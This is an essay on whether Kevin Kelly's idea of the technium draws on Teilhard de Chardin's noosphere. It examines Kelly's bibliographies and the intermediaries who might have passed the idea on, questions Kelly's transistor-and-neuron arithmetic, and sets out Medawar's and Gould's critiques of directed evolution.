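# Kevin Kelly's Technium and Teilhard de Chardin's Noosphere

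## Kelly, Teilhard and the evidence of a debt

Kevin Kelly (born 1952) is an American writer and editor who argues that all human technology forms a single self-organizing system, which he calls the technium. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who held that human thought forms a layer around the Earth, the noosphere, which evolves towards a final unity. Both men describe something that covers the planet, grows out of biological evolution and has tendencies of its own. The ideas are similar enough that readers sometimes assume Kelly got his from Teilhard. Whether he did depends on what he read and when, and his generously annotated reading lists provide a fair amount of evidence.

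### Teilhard and the ban on his books

Teilhard trained as a geologist and spent much of his working life in China, where he dated fossils and worked on the excavations that uncovered Peking Man, an extinct relative of modern humans. He had not gone there entirely by choice. His speculative essays alarmed Church officials, some of whom had begun to talk of excommunication, according to Erik Davis's *The Omega Network* (2008), an essay reworked from *Techgnosis*, his book on mysticism and information technology. Teilhard's superiors instead kept him in China for years and forbade him to publish his evolutionary philosophy, though his scientific papers continued to appear. He wrote his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, between 1938 and 1940, but it was still unpublished when he died in New York on Easter Sunday 1955. It came out in French within the year and in English in 1959.

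Despite the ban, one of Teilhard de Chardin's central essays, *The Formation of the Noosphere*, first appeared in 1947, as Vidal (2021) notes in *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, a commentary on the whole text. The essay begins with a note to reassure theologians, in which Teilhard writes that his account no more opposes Christian doctrine than palaeontology opposes the Creation. The ban would not have kept the books from Kelly, who was seven when the English translation of *The Phenomenon of Man* came out.

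Teilhard used "noosphere" to mean the layer of thinking substance that humanity forms around the Earth, above the layer of life, much as life forms a layer above the rock. He believed that evolution converges on a final unity of consciousness, the Omega Point, which draws evolution towards itself. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences* he describes the end of the process as a "point of collective reflection" and declines to guess how long mankind will take to reach it. His account is plainly teleological, because it explains evolution by the end towards which it moves, but it is less clear whether Kelly's is.

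### Kelly and the technium

Kelly came to the subject differently, and traces his sense that networks behave like living things to his own time online in the early 1980s. He had dropped out of college and spent most of the 1970s in remote parts of Asia, owning, by his account in *What Technology Wants* (2010), a sleeping bag, a change of clothes, a penknife and some cameras. He meant to keep technology in his life to a minimum. A borrowed Apple II and a guest account on an experimental conferencing system run by a professor in New Jersey changed his mind. He had expected computer networks to deaden people, but found something "unexpectedly organic" in them. The way the network cuts an email into pieces, sends them by several routes and reassembles them reminded him of how messages travel in an anthill.

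In 1980 Kelly began writing for the *Whole Earth Catalog*, the guide to reader-recommended tools that Stewart Brand had founded. He edited and published its offshoot, the *Whole Earth Review*, from 1984 to 1990, according to the biography accompanying his talk *Technium Unbound* (2014). He helped launch the WELL, an early online service, in 1985, and then *Wired*, the magazine of digital culture, where he was executive editor from its launch in 1993 until 1999.

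Kelly's first big book, *Out of Control* (1994), dates from the start of the *Wired* years. It is about what he calls vivisystems, which behave like living things whether they are natural or built. Publishers Weekly's review lists some of his examples, including the "group mind" of bee hives and ant colonies, computer models of ecosystems, and Biosphere 2, the sealed artificial habitat in Arizona. In Kelly's summary, machines and institutions must become more biological as they grow more complex, because nobody can manage them otherwise. Howard Rheingold's review took the book as a reply to Brand's old challenge to readers of the *Catalog*, that "we are as gods" and might as well get good at it. This reading places the book in a Californian lineage and does not rely on Teilhard to explain it.

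The word "technium" came later. Kelly had a blog under that title by February 2006, and Kelly (2007), in *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life*, uses the word for technology "as a whole system". His 2010 book gives the full definition, which covers machines, art, social institutions, software, law and philosophical concepts, together with the tendency of inventions to lead to further inventions. Kelly distinguishes the technium from a technology, which an inventor can patent, by noting that the technium includes the patent system itself. He considered using the word "culture" but rejected it as too small, because it leaves out the momentum by which tools produce more tools.

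Kelly also traces the idea's history. Johann Beckmann, an economics professor at Göttingen, published a textbook in 1802 that treated the separate crafts as one connected subject and called it technology. Kelly credits him with being among the first to see inventions as parts of a whole. He relates the word "technium" to the German *Technik* and the French *technique*, which he associates with French philosophers of technology. "Noosphere", a word coined for a man-made layer around the planet, would have been an obvious third relative, but Kelly does not mention it there.

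### What the two books cite

At the back of *What Technology Wants*, Kelly lists twenty-two of the hundreds of books he consulted, ranked by importance. Teilhard is not on the list. The top-ranked book is *Autonomous Technology* (1977) by Langdon Winner, a political theorist who studied the fear that technology has slipped out of human control. Kelly writes that Winner "comes closest to my own notions about technology's autonomy". He says he owes the book a lot, and he refers to it at least six times in his source notes.

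One entry on the list, for James Gardner's *Biocosm* (2003), is evidence against Kelly having read Teilhard closely. *Biocosm* argues that the cosmos is a living organism. Kelly calls it the only other book he knows of that covers the cosmic trends he is trying to capture, on a continuum from the inert universe through life to the "technosphere". But *The Phenomenon of Man* covers much of that continuum, from matter to life to thought. If Teilhard had been fresh in his mind, Kelly would probably have mentioned him here, if only to set him aside. Kelly may, however, have known the book well and left it out because its last stage is mind rather than machinery.

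The index of Kelly's 2010 book has no entry for Teilhard, the noosphere or the Omega Point. This is good evidence that Teilhard is not a topic of the book, but his name may still appear in it. An outside firm compiled the index, and an indexer can easily leave out a name mentioned only once, in passing.

The bibliography of *Out of Control* is much longer, with more than two hundred entries, most of them with a comment by Kelly. He credits Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* with leading him to write his own book. He says he owes much to Pierre de Latil, a French writer on cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), and "a couple of key ideas" to Robert Wesson, who wrote *Beyond Natural Selection* (1991). The acknowledgments begin, "Hardly an idea in this volume is mine alone." Teilhard has no entry of his own, and because Kelly names his sources so readily,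 this is some evidence against a debt.

Kelly does mention Teilhard, though, when he lists *Traces of Bygone Biospheres* (1987) by the Soviet geologist Andrey Lapo. He calls Lapo a "biomystic" who combines "Chardin's 'noosphere'" with Vladimir Vernadsky's geochemistry and Gaia, the British scientist James Lovelock's hypothesis that life and the planet regulate themselves as one system. Kelly found the book hard to read but intriguing. So by 1994, before he arrived at the technium, Kelly knew the word noosphere, knew it was Teilhard's, and expected his readers to recognize it. He may have known little more than that, since specialists shorten the name to Teilhard, not Chardin, and the remark doesn't show whether Kelly had read him.

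### Where Kelly names Teilhard later

In October 2008 Kelly published an essay on the internet as a global superorganism, a collection of individuals that acts as one organism. Make's *Global SuperOrganism* (2008) reprinted the opening, in which he says he is "not the first, nor the only one" to believe in one. He writes that others have treated it as "a lyrical metaphor at best, and as a mystical illusion at worst". "Mystical illusion" could well refer to Teilhard, but Kelly names no predecessor in the passage.

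He was more explicit in a talk in San Francisco on 12 November 2014 to the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking. According to Brand's summary of the talk, *Technium Unbound* (2014), Kelly listed the noosphere among the things the technium is not. The wording is Brand's, so it would be rash to infer much from a phrase, but the summary does establish that Kelly by then thought Teilhard's idea was close enough to his own that he needed to distinguish them.

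Kelly goes further in the last chapter of *The Inevitable* (2016), where he describes the planetary layer of linked people and machines. He calls it the "holos" and gives H. G. Wells's "world brain" and Teilhard's noosphere as earlier names for it. He openly acknowledges Teilhard as a predecessor there, but not as a source, and he does so six years after the book that set out the theory.

### Possible intermediaries

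Kelly could also have got Teilhard's ideas indirectly, through any of several writers. For each one, we would have to establish that Kelly drew on that writer and that the ideas he took came from Teilhard.

Kelly lists a 1986 English edition of Vernadsky's *The Biosphere* and devotes several pages of *Out of Control* to it. Vernadsky, a Russian geochemist writing in 1926, added up the mass of living things and treated them as a geological force that moves minerals around the planet. He argued that rocks owe their origin to life, so the boundary between the two begins to blur. Kelly extends this argument to machines. Humans burn fossil fuel to power machines, he reasons, and the machines alter the air, so they too become part of planetary life. If rocks are slow life, he concludes, "our machines are quicker slow life". This is recognizably an early form of the technium. The surrounding discussion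 mentions Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, Herbert Spencer, Alfred Lotka and Lovelock, but not Teilhard.

But Kelly probably didn't get Teilhard's ideas through Vernadsky, because Vernadsky at first influenced Teilhard. Vernadsky lectured in Paris in the early 1920s, and Teilhard and his friend the philosopher Édouard Le Roy developed the idea of the noosphere with Vernadsky's biosphere in mind. Vernadsky adopted their word only afterwards, so the noosphere does not appear in *The Biosphere*. Henri Bergson also influenced Teilhard, who read him as a young man and took a great deal from him. Kelly lists Bergson's *Creative Evolution* as a classic on the idea that "some vital force" drives evolution. In both cases, the documents show Kelly reading Teilhard's sources.

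Two writers who draw on the same sources can end up with very similar ideas without one borrowing from the other. Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* traces the notion of a planetary intelligence through Spencer, the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet, Wells and Teilhard, among others. It separates those who saw society as an organism from those who wanted a universal store of knowledge and those who expected a higher level of mind to emerge. Kelly could have encountered this tradition without Teilhard. His 1994 list includes Spencer, William Morton Wheeler's 1928 essay on emergence and the development of societies, and Edward O. Wilson's *The Insect Societies*, which Kelly recommends as "required meditations for Net-mind". Kelly wrote about hives at length, and he could have taken the idea of the superorganism from ants and bees alone.

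If Kelly picked up the noosphere from anyone in particular before 1994, it was plausibly from the people around Biosphere 2. Synergetic Press, a small publisher, brought out the English editions of Vernadsky and Lapo as well as the proceedings of a workshop held at the Biosphere 2 site. Kelly also interviewed John Allen, who had conceived the project. Kelly is on record as having read Lapo, but it is conjecture that he discussed Teilhard with Allen or anyone else there.

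The second difficulty concerns Robert Wright, an American journalist. His *Three Scientists and Their Gods* (1988) profiles three thinkers in search of a unifying theory of information. Kelly says he reread it after finishing *Out of Control* and realized that it was "probably closest to my own in spirit and range". He had therefore read it before, and it could have shaped his own book. He also stayed in touch with Wright, whom he thanks in his 2010 book as one of the experts he consulted. That book cites Wright's *Nonzero* (2000), which discusses Teilhard by name, but only once, for a point about what a thing is designed for that has nothing to do with the noosphere. Kelly's reading of Wright is documented, but it is conjecture that Teilhard's ideas reached him that way.

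There is less evidence that Eric Chaisson, a physicist on the 2010 reading list, links Kelly to Teilhard. A newspaper columnist suggested in Science Musings (2002) that Chaisson's *Cosmic Evolution* gives a more rigorous treatment of the inevitable direction that Teilhard saw in evolution. This comparison does not show that Chaisson used Teilhard's work, let alone that Kelly encountered Teilhard's ideas through Chaisson.

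Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, is another possible route from Teilhard to Kelly, though also a conjectural one. He quoted Teilhard in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) and explained the noosphere as a technological brain for the world, which is closer to Kelly than anything in Teilhard's own phrasing. *Wired* named McLuhan its patron saint on the masthead. But the 1994 bibliography has no entry for him, and the 2010 index lists him on only one page, the same page it lists for technology as an extension of the human body. Kelly could have taken that idea, McLuhan's best-known thesis, from McLuhan without drawing on Teilhard.

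In 1995 *Wired* ran an article about Teilhard by Jennifer Cobb Kreisberg, *A Globe, Clothing Itself with a Brain*, which presented him as an obscure priest who had laid down the philosophical framework for a planetary, "Net-based consciousness" fifty years earlier. *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* (Steinhart, 2008) cites it for the view that Teilhard was the first to envision the internet. Kelly was executive editor of *Wired* at the time and says that he "curated" the magazine's content for its first seven years, so he very likely read the article.

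Davis connects Teilhard with the same milieu. He says Teilhard anticipated the "fusion (and confusion) of the made and the born" among later thinkers about machines and organisms. Kelly also favours the phrase "the made and the born", but Davis does not name Kelly, and both men may have taken it from E. E. Cummings, who contrasted a world of made with a world of born in a poem of the 1940s.

Kreisberg's *Wired* article cannot be the origin of Kelly's idea of planetary machine-life, because it appeared the year after *Out of Control*, which already contained that idea. It could have influenced the technium, a word Kelly took up some ten years later, but the only evidence that it did is that he worked at *Wired* when the magazine published it.

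## A layer of thought and a layer of machines

### How the noosphere forms

Teilhard de Chardin begins his 1947 essay by asking, as a zoologist, why humans have spread over the planet at least as widely as the reptiles or the mammals ever did, when anatomically they are only a minor offshoot of the primates. He expects them one day to wipe out or domesticate every other animal. He attributes their success to reflection, the power to know that one knows.

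Teilhard argues that before humans, the tree of life only branched, as each line of descent kept specializing and splitting. Reflective creatures can communicate, plan together and form ties outside their own line, so the human branches began to grow back towards one another. He calls this drawing together of minds and peoples "convergence", which differs from the biologist's use of the word for the same form evolving more than once.

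Because the Earth is a closed globe, a growing population eventually runs out of empty land, and people live closer together. Travel and communications also extend each person's reach until it covers the whole surface. Teilhard compares the result to a heavenly body that heats up as it contracts. People under this pressure find it harder every day to act or think except collectively.

Teilhard then goes through the organs of the collective body, beginning with its heredity, by which he means everything people pass on outside their genes, through schools, libraries, law, religion and science. He concedes that a newborn today is as helpless as a newborn Peking Man, but says that today's child is born into this store of memory and that nobody can remove the child from it without causing injury. Most of the store would also count as part of Kelly's technium.

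Teilhard next turns to machines, and here the essay comes closest to Kelly. Other animals turned their limbs into tools, such as hooves, pincers and wings, and could not then turn them back. Humans kept their general-purpose hands and made their tools outside the body. Citing a 1932 work on machines by Jacques Lafitte, Teilhard writes that the detached tool "develops a kind of autonomous vitality". One person may invent it, but it soon belongs to everyone, and it depends on all the other tools in use. Every machine now "comes into being as a function of every other machine", and together they form "a single gigantic network girdling the earth".

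The third organ is a collective brain, and machines help to build that too. Teilhard says that radio and television already link people in a shared consciousness, and that electronic computers, of which only a handful existed in 1947, will speed up thought. Machines also free people from manual work. He tells economists not to be horrified by unemployment, because people without work can go into research, which he expects to become humanity's main occupation. He calls finding them new jobs at the machines "a biological absurdity".

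Teilhard limits the comparison between the noosphere and a brain. Because people think and nerve cells do not, he calls the noosphere a "Brain of brains". He also does not claim that it has a self, writing that no centre of superhuman consciousness has yet appeared on Earth. He puts the final centring of humanity on itself perhaps several million years away, with the Omega Point beyond it.

### From the hive mind to the technium

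In *Out of Control* (1994), Kelly used the "hive mind" of bees as a model for electronic networks. A hive can regulate its temperature, which a single bee cannot do, as Kelly explained in his 2014 talk. The hive's memory lasts for years, although a bee lives for about six weeks. No amount of watching a single bee would show how the hive behaves. One passage in the book, which Elon University keeps in its database of early predictions about the internet, describes a "global mind" that emerges from the union of computers and nature, "of telephones and human brains and more". Kelly expects its thoughts to be "out of our control and beyond our understanding", and predicts that a new spiritualism will follow.

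Teilhard also mentions hives and anthills, but as the most advanced collectives in nature before humans, limited because they never grew beyond a single family. He expects the members of his collective brain to understand what it thinks. He says nobody could have worked out the idea of evolution alone, but everybody can share in it once it exists. Kelly's bee, by contrast, never finds out what the hive knows. This large difference between two similar-sounding ideas was already present sixteen years before Kelly's book on the technium.

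By 2010 Kelly's emphasis had shifted to the machinery. He rejected the word "culture" because it leaves out the momentum of invention, and he found "technology" too narrow because it can mean a single method or set of tools, as in "biotechnology" or the technology of the Stone Age. He wanted a name for the whole system in which tools depend on other tools, as when a saw is needed to cut a hammer's handle and a hammer to pound the saw's blade.

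Kelly gave a better example in the talk. Thomas Thwaites, working in England, tried to build an electric toaster from raw materials, and smelted the copper ore in his back garden. The toaster cost about two thousand dollars, compared with thirty for one from a shop, and ran for thirty seconds. Teilhard could have used the same story to support his claim that no machine comes into being alone. This is only a resemblance, though, and a fairly natural one between people who look at industry as a whole.

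### The technium's autonomy

Kelly claims that the technium has become partly autonomous as well as interdependent. He counts a thing as autonomous if it shows any of five traits: self-repair, self-defence, self-maintenance (securing energy and disposing of waste), control of its own goals, and self-improvement. He admits that no system in the technium shows all of them. Drones steer themselves but cannot repair themselves. Communication networks can repair themselves but do not reproduce, and computer viruses reproduce but do not improve. He thinks autonomy comes in degrees, and points out that a human infant would die without its mother.

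The word "any" makes this test easy to pass. A network that reroutes traffic around a broken cable is autonomous by Kelly's standard, and few people would object. He makes a much stronger claim about the technium as a whole, which he compares to a complex organism that "often follows its own urges". But his examples are all parts of the technium, and whether the whole can repair itself depends on whether the engineers who mend the cables belong to it. If they do, it repairs itself as a city does, through its inhabitants; otherwise, it can't repair itself for long. Kelly's definition of the technium includes social institutions, so the first reading suits him better, but on that reading the technium still depends on people.

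Kelly uses "wants" to mean the technium's tendencies, not conscious wishes. He illustrates them with PR2, a research robot that could find a power socket and plug itself in. Before its programmers had perfected the software, one robot kept trying to plug itself in even when its battery was full. Kelly calls this an unexpected want, though it would be at least as natural to call it a bug.

Kelly has also lowered his estimate of how far the process has gone. His 2008 essay *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* set out four successive levels of superorganism: manufactured, autonomous, smart and conscious. He suspected that the world's connected computers had passed through the first two and were entering the third. In 2014, after six more years of rapid growth, he placed the technium "somewhere just above the manufactured level" and compared it to a planet-sized mushroom.

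### Counting transistors and neurons

Kelly compares the technium to the human brain as evidence that something mind-like is forming. In his 2010 book, he writes that the technium contains 170 quadrillion (170 million billion) computer chips, and that its transistors are about as numerous as the neurons in a brain. These figures cannot both be right, because a brain has only about 86 billion neurons and, by his own account, even the smallest chip has 100,000 transistors. The chip figure would also mean that there were about 25 million chips for every person alive.

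The number comes from *Dimensions of the One Machine*, a 2007 post on Kelly's blog, The Technium, where it is a count of transistors. He multiplied a billion online computers by a billion transistors each, divided by about ten because most had fewer, and added something for phones and handheld devices. "Chips" in the book is therefore a mistake. The comparison is still wrong for transistors, because 170 quadrillion is some two million times the number of neurons. Kelly had noticed the gap in 2007, but he put it at five orders of magnitude when his own figures give six. Later in the book he gives another total, 100 quadrillion transistors in a billion computers, which is also more than a million times the number of neurons.

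Kelly's comparison of links between web pages to synapses, the connections between neurons, works better. The book again gives two answers. On page 14 the numbers of links and synapses are about equal, but on page 331 the brain has about a hundred times as many synapses as the web has links. For the second answer, Kelly takes a trillion pages with 60 links each and arrives at a trillion links, but the product is 60 trillion. That is in the same range as the 100 trillion synapses he assumes, so the corrected total supports the answer on page 14.

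But the 60 trillion is mostly guesswork. In the post on The Technium, Kelly counts 20 billion pages that search engines could reach and another 900 billion they could not. The average of 62 links per page comes from the searchable pages, and he assumes it holds for the other 98 per cent. The searchable pages alone give about 1.2 trillion links, and the brain again has a hundred times as many.

Kelly's figure for the network's speed is also doubtful. He says it processes searches at 14 kilohertz, but the source he cites gives a figure of 61 billion searches for August 2007, which is nearly 23,000 a second. Hertz is a strange unit for searches, too, because it suits a repeating cycle, such as a processor's clock, and searches are separate requests from people who don't coordinate their timing.

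Even if the totals matched, we could infer very little about a mind from them. Kelly himself notes that a sperm whale's brain is about six times the size of a human's, and that the small people who once lived on the Indonesian island of Flores may have been no duller than we are, with brains a third as large. He concludes that absolute brain size and intelligence have no significant correlation. If we can't rank two animals by counting their brain cells, it is hard to see how counting transistors could show that a network resembles either of them. A transistor is a switch, while a neuron takes in signals from thousands of others, and the chips in a working network would give the same total if they sat unconnected in a warehouse. By 2014 Kelly was telling his audience that the numbers "don't really mean anything", although he went on to repeat the comparison.

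His argument from learning is more interesting. Kelly writes that people teach the network to connect a word with a picture when they caption a photograph online, and teach it what they find important when they click on a link. A brain also changes its connections with experience, so the two systems work alike in this respect, although people still do the network's teaching. The similarity would be just as strong if the network had a tenth as many transistors.

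### Traffic from the system itself

Kelly also believes that the network has begun to send signals of its own. He writes that computer scientists cannot account for all the bits in its traffic, and that after they have explained most of the errors, a few per cent remain that "somehow changed themselves". He infers that a small part of what the technium communicates comes from the system at large: "The technium is whispering to itself." For this he cites Smith's *The Dynamics of Internet Traffic* (2008), a review of research by engineers and physicists on patterns in data flow.

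The claim about errors seems to go back to a 2002 study of some 300 million packets, the small bundles in which data crosses the internet. Kelly describes the study in *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*. A very small share of the packets were malformed, and the researchers could not trace about 5 per cent of those to an attack or a known bug. Kelly acknowledges that unknown hackers or undiscovered bugs might be responsible, but suggests that a malformed packet "could also be an emergent signal". The book presents this speculation as the explanation.

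He was probably thinking of Bykova (2002), *Statistical Analysis of Malformed Packets and their Origins in the Modern Internet*, a master's thesis at Ohio University. Bykova monitored the university's main internet link, which served about 20,000 computers, and a dormitory network with about 2,500. Her software logged packets whose headers, the part that carries addresses and instructions, broke the rules or looked out of place, and she sorted them by possible cause. She did not examine their contents. She warns that a sender can fake the source address and that this is hard to check from a single packet, so we should expect some packets of unknown origin. She excluded packets that failed the check for corruption, so the remaining oddities had most likely left somebody's computer in that condition, which is hard to reconcile with bits that changed themselves.

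Kelly's argument from the overall pattern of traffic is stronger. Old telephone traffic was close to random, but internet traffic is self-similar: its bursts look much the same over short and long periods. He treats this as a sign of self-organization but grants that it "doesn't prove autonomy". Smith also calls the internet self-organized, but adds that it is an engineered system whose behaviour depends on its protocols. TCP, which carried about 95 per cent of the bytes, adjusts its sending rate in response to feedback from the network. Engineers wrote that rule, and it can lead to large patterns that nobody planned, even if the network has no self.

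In 2008 Kelly hoped to find a falsifiable claim about the superorganism. When Stewart Brand asked him about this in 2014, Kelly said he didn't have a very good answer. He thought a very large network that ran for a long time without doing anything unexpected might count against the idea. His theory is unlikely to fail that test, because any complicated system occasionally surprises its operators. He described the idea as still on the edge of poetry. Teilhard set a less demanding standard. He treated coherence and fruitfulness as the marks of truth and challenged doubters to suggest something better.

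### The noosphere and the holos

The same talk contains Kelly's fullest comparison with Teilhard. Kelly tells the audience that he is not talking about Gaia, Wells's world brain or the noosphere, which he credits to both Le Roy and Teilhard. He explains the noosphere as something like a collective human consciousness, then adds, "That's maybe one version of the noosphere." He says the technium is not "just that". Twenty minutes later he says that by connecting everyone on the planet "we're also making a noosphere", and that this noosphere, the technium and Gaia are three faces of one larger thing. He proposes to call it the holos, because *Star Wars* had already used his earlier choice, "holosphere". Its parts change at different speeds, Gaia over eons, humanity over centuries and the technium within months or days.

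This is too narrow an account of the 1947 essay. Teilhard's noosphere has libraries, laws and a worldwide network of machines among its organs, and he says that computers and broadcasting help to create its collective thought. Two of Kelly's three faces therefore already belong to Teilhard's noosphere. Kelly had some excuse, because Teilhard also defines the noosphere as an envelope of "thinking substance" and puts thought at the centre of the machinery, as its "inventive core". A reader who knew only that definition would describe the noosphere roughly as Kelly did.

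Kelly adds to Teilhard's idea by including the living Earth as the third face of the holos and treating it as an equal partner. Teilhard places the noosphere "outside and above the biosphere" and expects people eventually to wipe out or domesticate the other animals and even the plants.

### Lanier's objection

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, attacked the idea of a collective mind online in *Digital Maoism*, a 2006 essay on the website Edge. He discusses Kelly as a friend who had been thinking about the hive mind. Lanier argues that websites which pool anonymous contributions hide their contributors, so the text seems to come from the internet itself. Readers then credit the collective with a wisdom it lacks and undervalue the individuals who did the work. He grants that crowds are good at some tasks with simple answers, such as setting a price,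 but he doesn't trust them to frame the question.

In the discussion that Edge published afterwards, Kelly conceded that the hive mind is dumb and needs some design and control from above to get where people want to go. He still thought that it goes much further than anyone expects, and gave Wikipedia as his example. This is a sensible position, but a hive mind that works best under editors is different from the global mind he described in 1994, whose thoughts no one would be able to control.

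Teilhard de Chardin had answered a similar objection sixty years earlier from his friend the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who wanted "everything for the individual". Teilhard replied that everything does begin with the individual but reaches its fulfilment at a higher level. He also admitted that people who come together mechanically, like meshing gears, cancel one another out or turn into machines themselves. Only a union based on sympathy, he thought, makes them more fully persons. He could have accepted much of Lanier's case against anonymous pooling and still believed in a collective mind. Kelly can't make this distinction between kinds of union with his five traits, since a network might repair, defend and improve itself whatever it did to the people in it.

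## Whether evolution and technology have a direction

### Teilhard's two energies

Teilhard thought that the noosphere continued a process as old as matter. According to his law of complexity-consciousness, matter gains inner awareness as its organization grows more complex, so a cell has a little more inner life than a molecule, and a monkey has far more than a cell. He arrived at this by assuming that evolution never produces anything wholly new, so if people are conscious, the matter they came from must have had some rudiment of consciousness.

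Teilhard proposes two kinds of energy in *The Phenomenon of Man* to explain why matter should become more complex. Tangential energy, the kind physicists measure, links each thing to others at the same level of organization. Radial energy is psychic and draws things toward greater complexity. A small change in tangential energy can release a large change in radial energy, and Teilhard thinks this happened when human thought began. He compares the ape's mind to water just below boiling point, which needs only a little more heat to become steam. The mind became something new in the same way, although the ape's body hardly changed.

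Nobody can measure an animal's inner awareness, so Teilhard looked at its nervous system instead. He found that brains became more elaborate along the line leading to humans, and took this as proof that evolution has a direction. He called this directed growth orthogenesis, and kept the word although other biologists wanted to drop it. It usually meant that evolution follows a set course that natural selection alone can't explain. Teilhard's version was fairly loose, because he accepted that life gropes its way forward by trial and error on an enormous scale, though he thought the groping had a bias.

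### Medawar's review

*The Phenomenon of Man* did very well in English. Bernard Towers, in *Teilhard de Chardin*, reports that several well-known critics picked it as their book of the year and that one in the *Sunday Times* thought it might be the book of the century. The British biologist Peter Medawar, who had just won a Nobel Prize, thought most of it was nonsense. His 1961 review, also titled *The Phenomenon of Man*, is so rude about Teilhard that readers can easily miss its arguments.

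Medawar's most serious complaint is that Teilhard "cheats with words". Teilhard presents the book as a scientific treatise, but he uses "energy", "force" and "dimension" as metaphors while expecting them to have the authority they have in physics. Teilhard also says that complexity increases in geometrical progression, although nobody has a scale for measuring it. Medawar finds no evidence for a main line of evolution either. Teilhard gets one by concentrating on brains, setting plants aside and passing awkwardly over insects. Someone who cared most about flight or photosynthesis could draw a different main line, ending in a different organism.

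The best defence of Teilhard starts from what Medawar concedes. He grants that evolution often increases order, and suggests that "information", which engineers can define fairly precisely, would be a better name for what Teilhard calls radial energy. He also thinks that the biology of his day lacked a proper theory of where new variations come from. He speculates that genetic material may tend to produce variants more elaborate than the organism needs, which would give evolution a bias towards complexity with a chemical cause. A defender could therefore keep Teilhard's claim that evolution has a direction without his psychic energy, but would also have to give up complexity-consciousness, because information is not the same as awareness.

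Another philosophical defence comes from panpsychism, the respectable position that matter must have a trace of experience in it. Some philosophers of mind still hold this view because they cannot see how wholly unconscious matter could produce experience. But panpsychism only puts consciousness at the beginning and gives no reason to expect more of it later. *Science Survey* reported at the time that the philosopher Anthony Kenny, then a Catholic priest, thought Teilhard had kept the assumptions of Descartes, who divided mind from matter, even while attacking Descartes's conclusions. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, was kinder in a 1960 review, part of which appears in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023). He admired some passages, but doubted a book that people with opposite views could read with equal enthusiasm.

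### Direction without progress

Kelly first took up the subject in chapter 21 of *Out of Control*, where he begins by rejecting the idea of progress. He pictures all living species as dots on the surface of an inflating sphere whose radius is the time since life began. Humans and the gut bacterium *E. coli* are equally far from the centre, so neither is more evolved. Teilhard could not have accepted this, because he put humans at the top of the main axis of evolution.

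Kelly still thinks that evolution may have a direction. He imagines a film of the history of life running backwards, so that millions of species dwindle and melt into one speck of protein, and asks whether a visitor would take the speck for "the alpha or the omega". (The phrase comes from the Book of Revelation, so it is no sign that he had Teilhard in mind.)

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould used a similar image to argue the opposite. He wrote in *Wonderful Life* that if we could replay the tape of life from the start, we would not recognize the result. He compared evolution to water falling on a broad, even slope. The first drops cut grooves at random, later water deepens them, and every run leaves a different landscape. Kelly says in *Out of Control* that he tried this repeatedly in a sandbox and always got gentle gullies, never arches or volcano cones. He concludes that evolution's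 general form is predictable, though its details may not be.

Gould could probably have accepted the result. He wanted to know whether anything like humans would appear in a second run, which is more like asking whether one particular gully would form again. Gravity also pulls all the water in the sandbox the same way, and Kelly needs to show that something equivalent acts on life.

Many of the orthogenesists of around 1900, Kelly says, were supernaturalists who thought evolution had a direction because God or "some mysterious vital force" directed it. Teilhard's radial energy would fit that description, though Kelly does not name him. Machines persuade Kelly that purpose can arise without any such force. A thermostat works toward a set temperature. Genghis, an insect-like robot from Rodney Brooks's laboratory at MIT, tried to climb over phone books, although its simple circuits had no goals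 of their own. Kelly also cites Mark Bedau and Norman Packard, two complexity theorists who measured evolving systems and concluded that deterministic systems "may be teleological". He suggests "urge" or "tendency" for readers who dislike hearing "goal" and "evolution" together.

The machines show that parts without goals can carry out a purpose, but they are weak evidence because a person supplied that purpose by setting the thermostat's temperature or designing Genghis to walk. Bedau and Packard's work is closer to the evidence Kelly needs, but he reports only their conclusion.

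Kelly then lists seven trends in *Out of Control*, all of which allow exceptions:

- irreversibility, because evolution rarely backs up;
- increasing complexity;
- increasing diversity;
- increasing numbers of individuals;
- increasing specialization;
- increasing codependency, as organisms come to rely on other organisms more than on rock and water;
- increasing evolvability, or the capacity to evolve further.

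Kelly takes evolvability from the zoologist Richard Dawkins, who noticed while breeding creatures on a computer that some innovations, such as a segmented body, make many others possible. He admits that some entries on his list are weaker. Whales, for example, went back to the sea. The number of species has grown since the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago, but Gould argued that the number of basic body plans has fallen, so whether diversity has risen depends on what one counts.

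Gould also told Kelly that the trend towards complexity is an "artifact", because simple things have to come first. Kelly asks why, in that case, life did not stop at bacteria and produce millions more one-celled varieties. To a large extent it did, since much of life is still microbial, as the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne pointed out in his 2010 *New York Times* review of Kelly's later book. Coyne calls the rise in complexity a default trend. If life starts with the simplest possible cell, and complexity cannot fall below that minimum but is otherwise as likely to fall as to rise at each step, some lineages will become more complex and the average will rise without any drive towards complexity. Detecting a real drive would require checking whether lineages that begin well above the minimum gain complexity more often than they lose it. Kelly reports that the few studies of particular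 lineages had found complexity sometimes increasing and sometimes not.

### Exotropy and the energy of a computer chip

In 1994 Kelly called all progress in life an illusion, but in *What Technology Wants* (2010) he writes that "Progress is real" and that it began in biological evolution, a view much closer to Teilhard's.

He also renamed the "rising flow" "exotropy", meaning the build-up of order and information against the general drift to disorder that physicists call entropy. Exotropy does not break the laws of physics, because living things offset their order by giving off waste heat. In Kelly's example, an eagle lives on a hundred trout a year, and indirectly on a million blades of grass. Teilhard also thought of life as a cosmic force that complements entropy, according to the summary of his essay *What is Life?* in organism.earth's *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*. The resemblance is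 close, but Kelly credits the word to the philosopher Max More, who spelled it "extropy", and cites nothing by Teilhard.

Their outlines of cosmic history differ more. Cabinet (2017) lists Teilhard's stages as the development of the Earth, life, brains, humankind, the noosphere and finally cosmic consciousness. In Kelly's history, energy dominates the early universe, then matter, then information. Unlike Teilhard's, it has no place for an inner life of matter. But Kelly calls exotropy "a force in its own right" while admitting that we have no useful way to measure it in brains or books, and Medawar had objected to the same combination in Teilhard's work.

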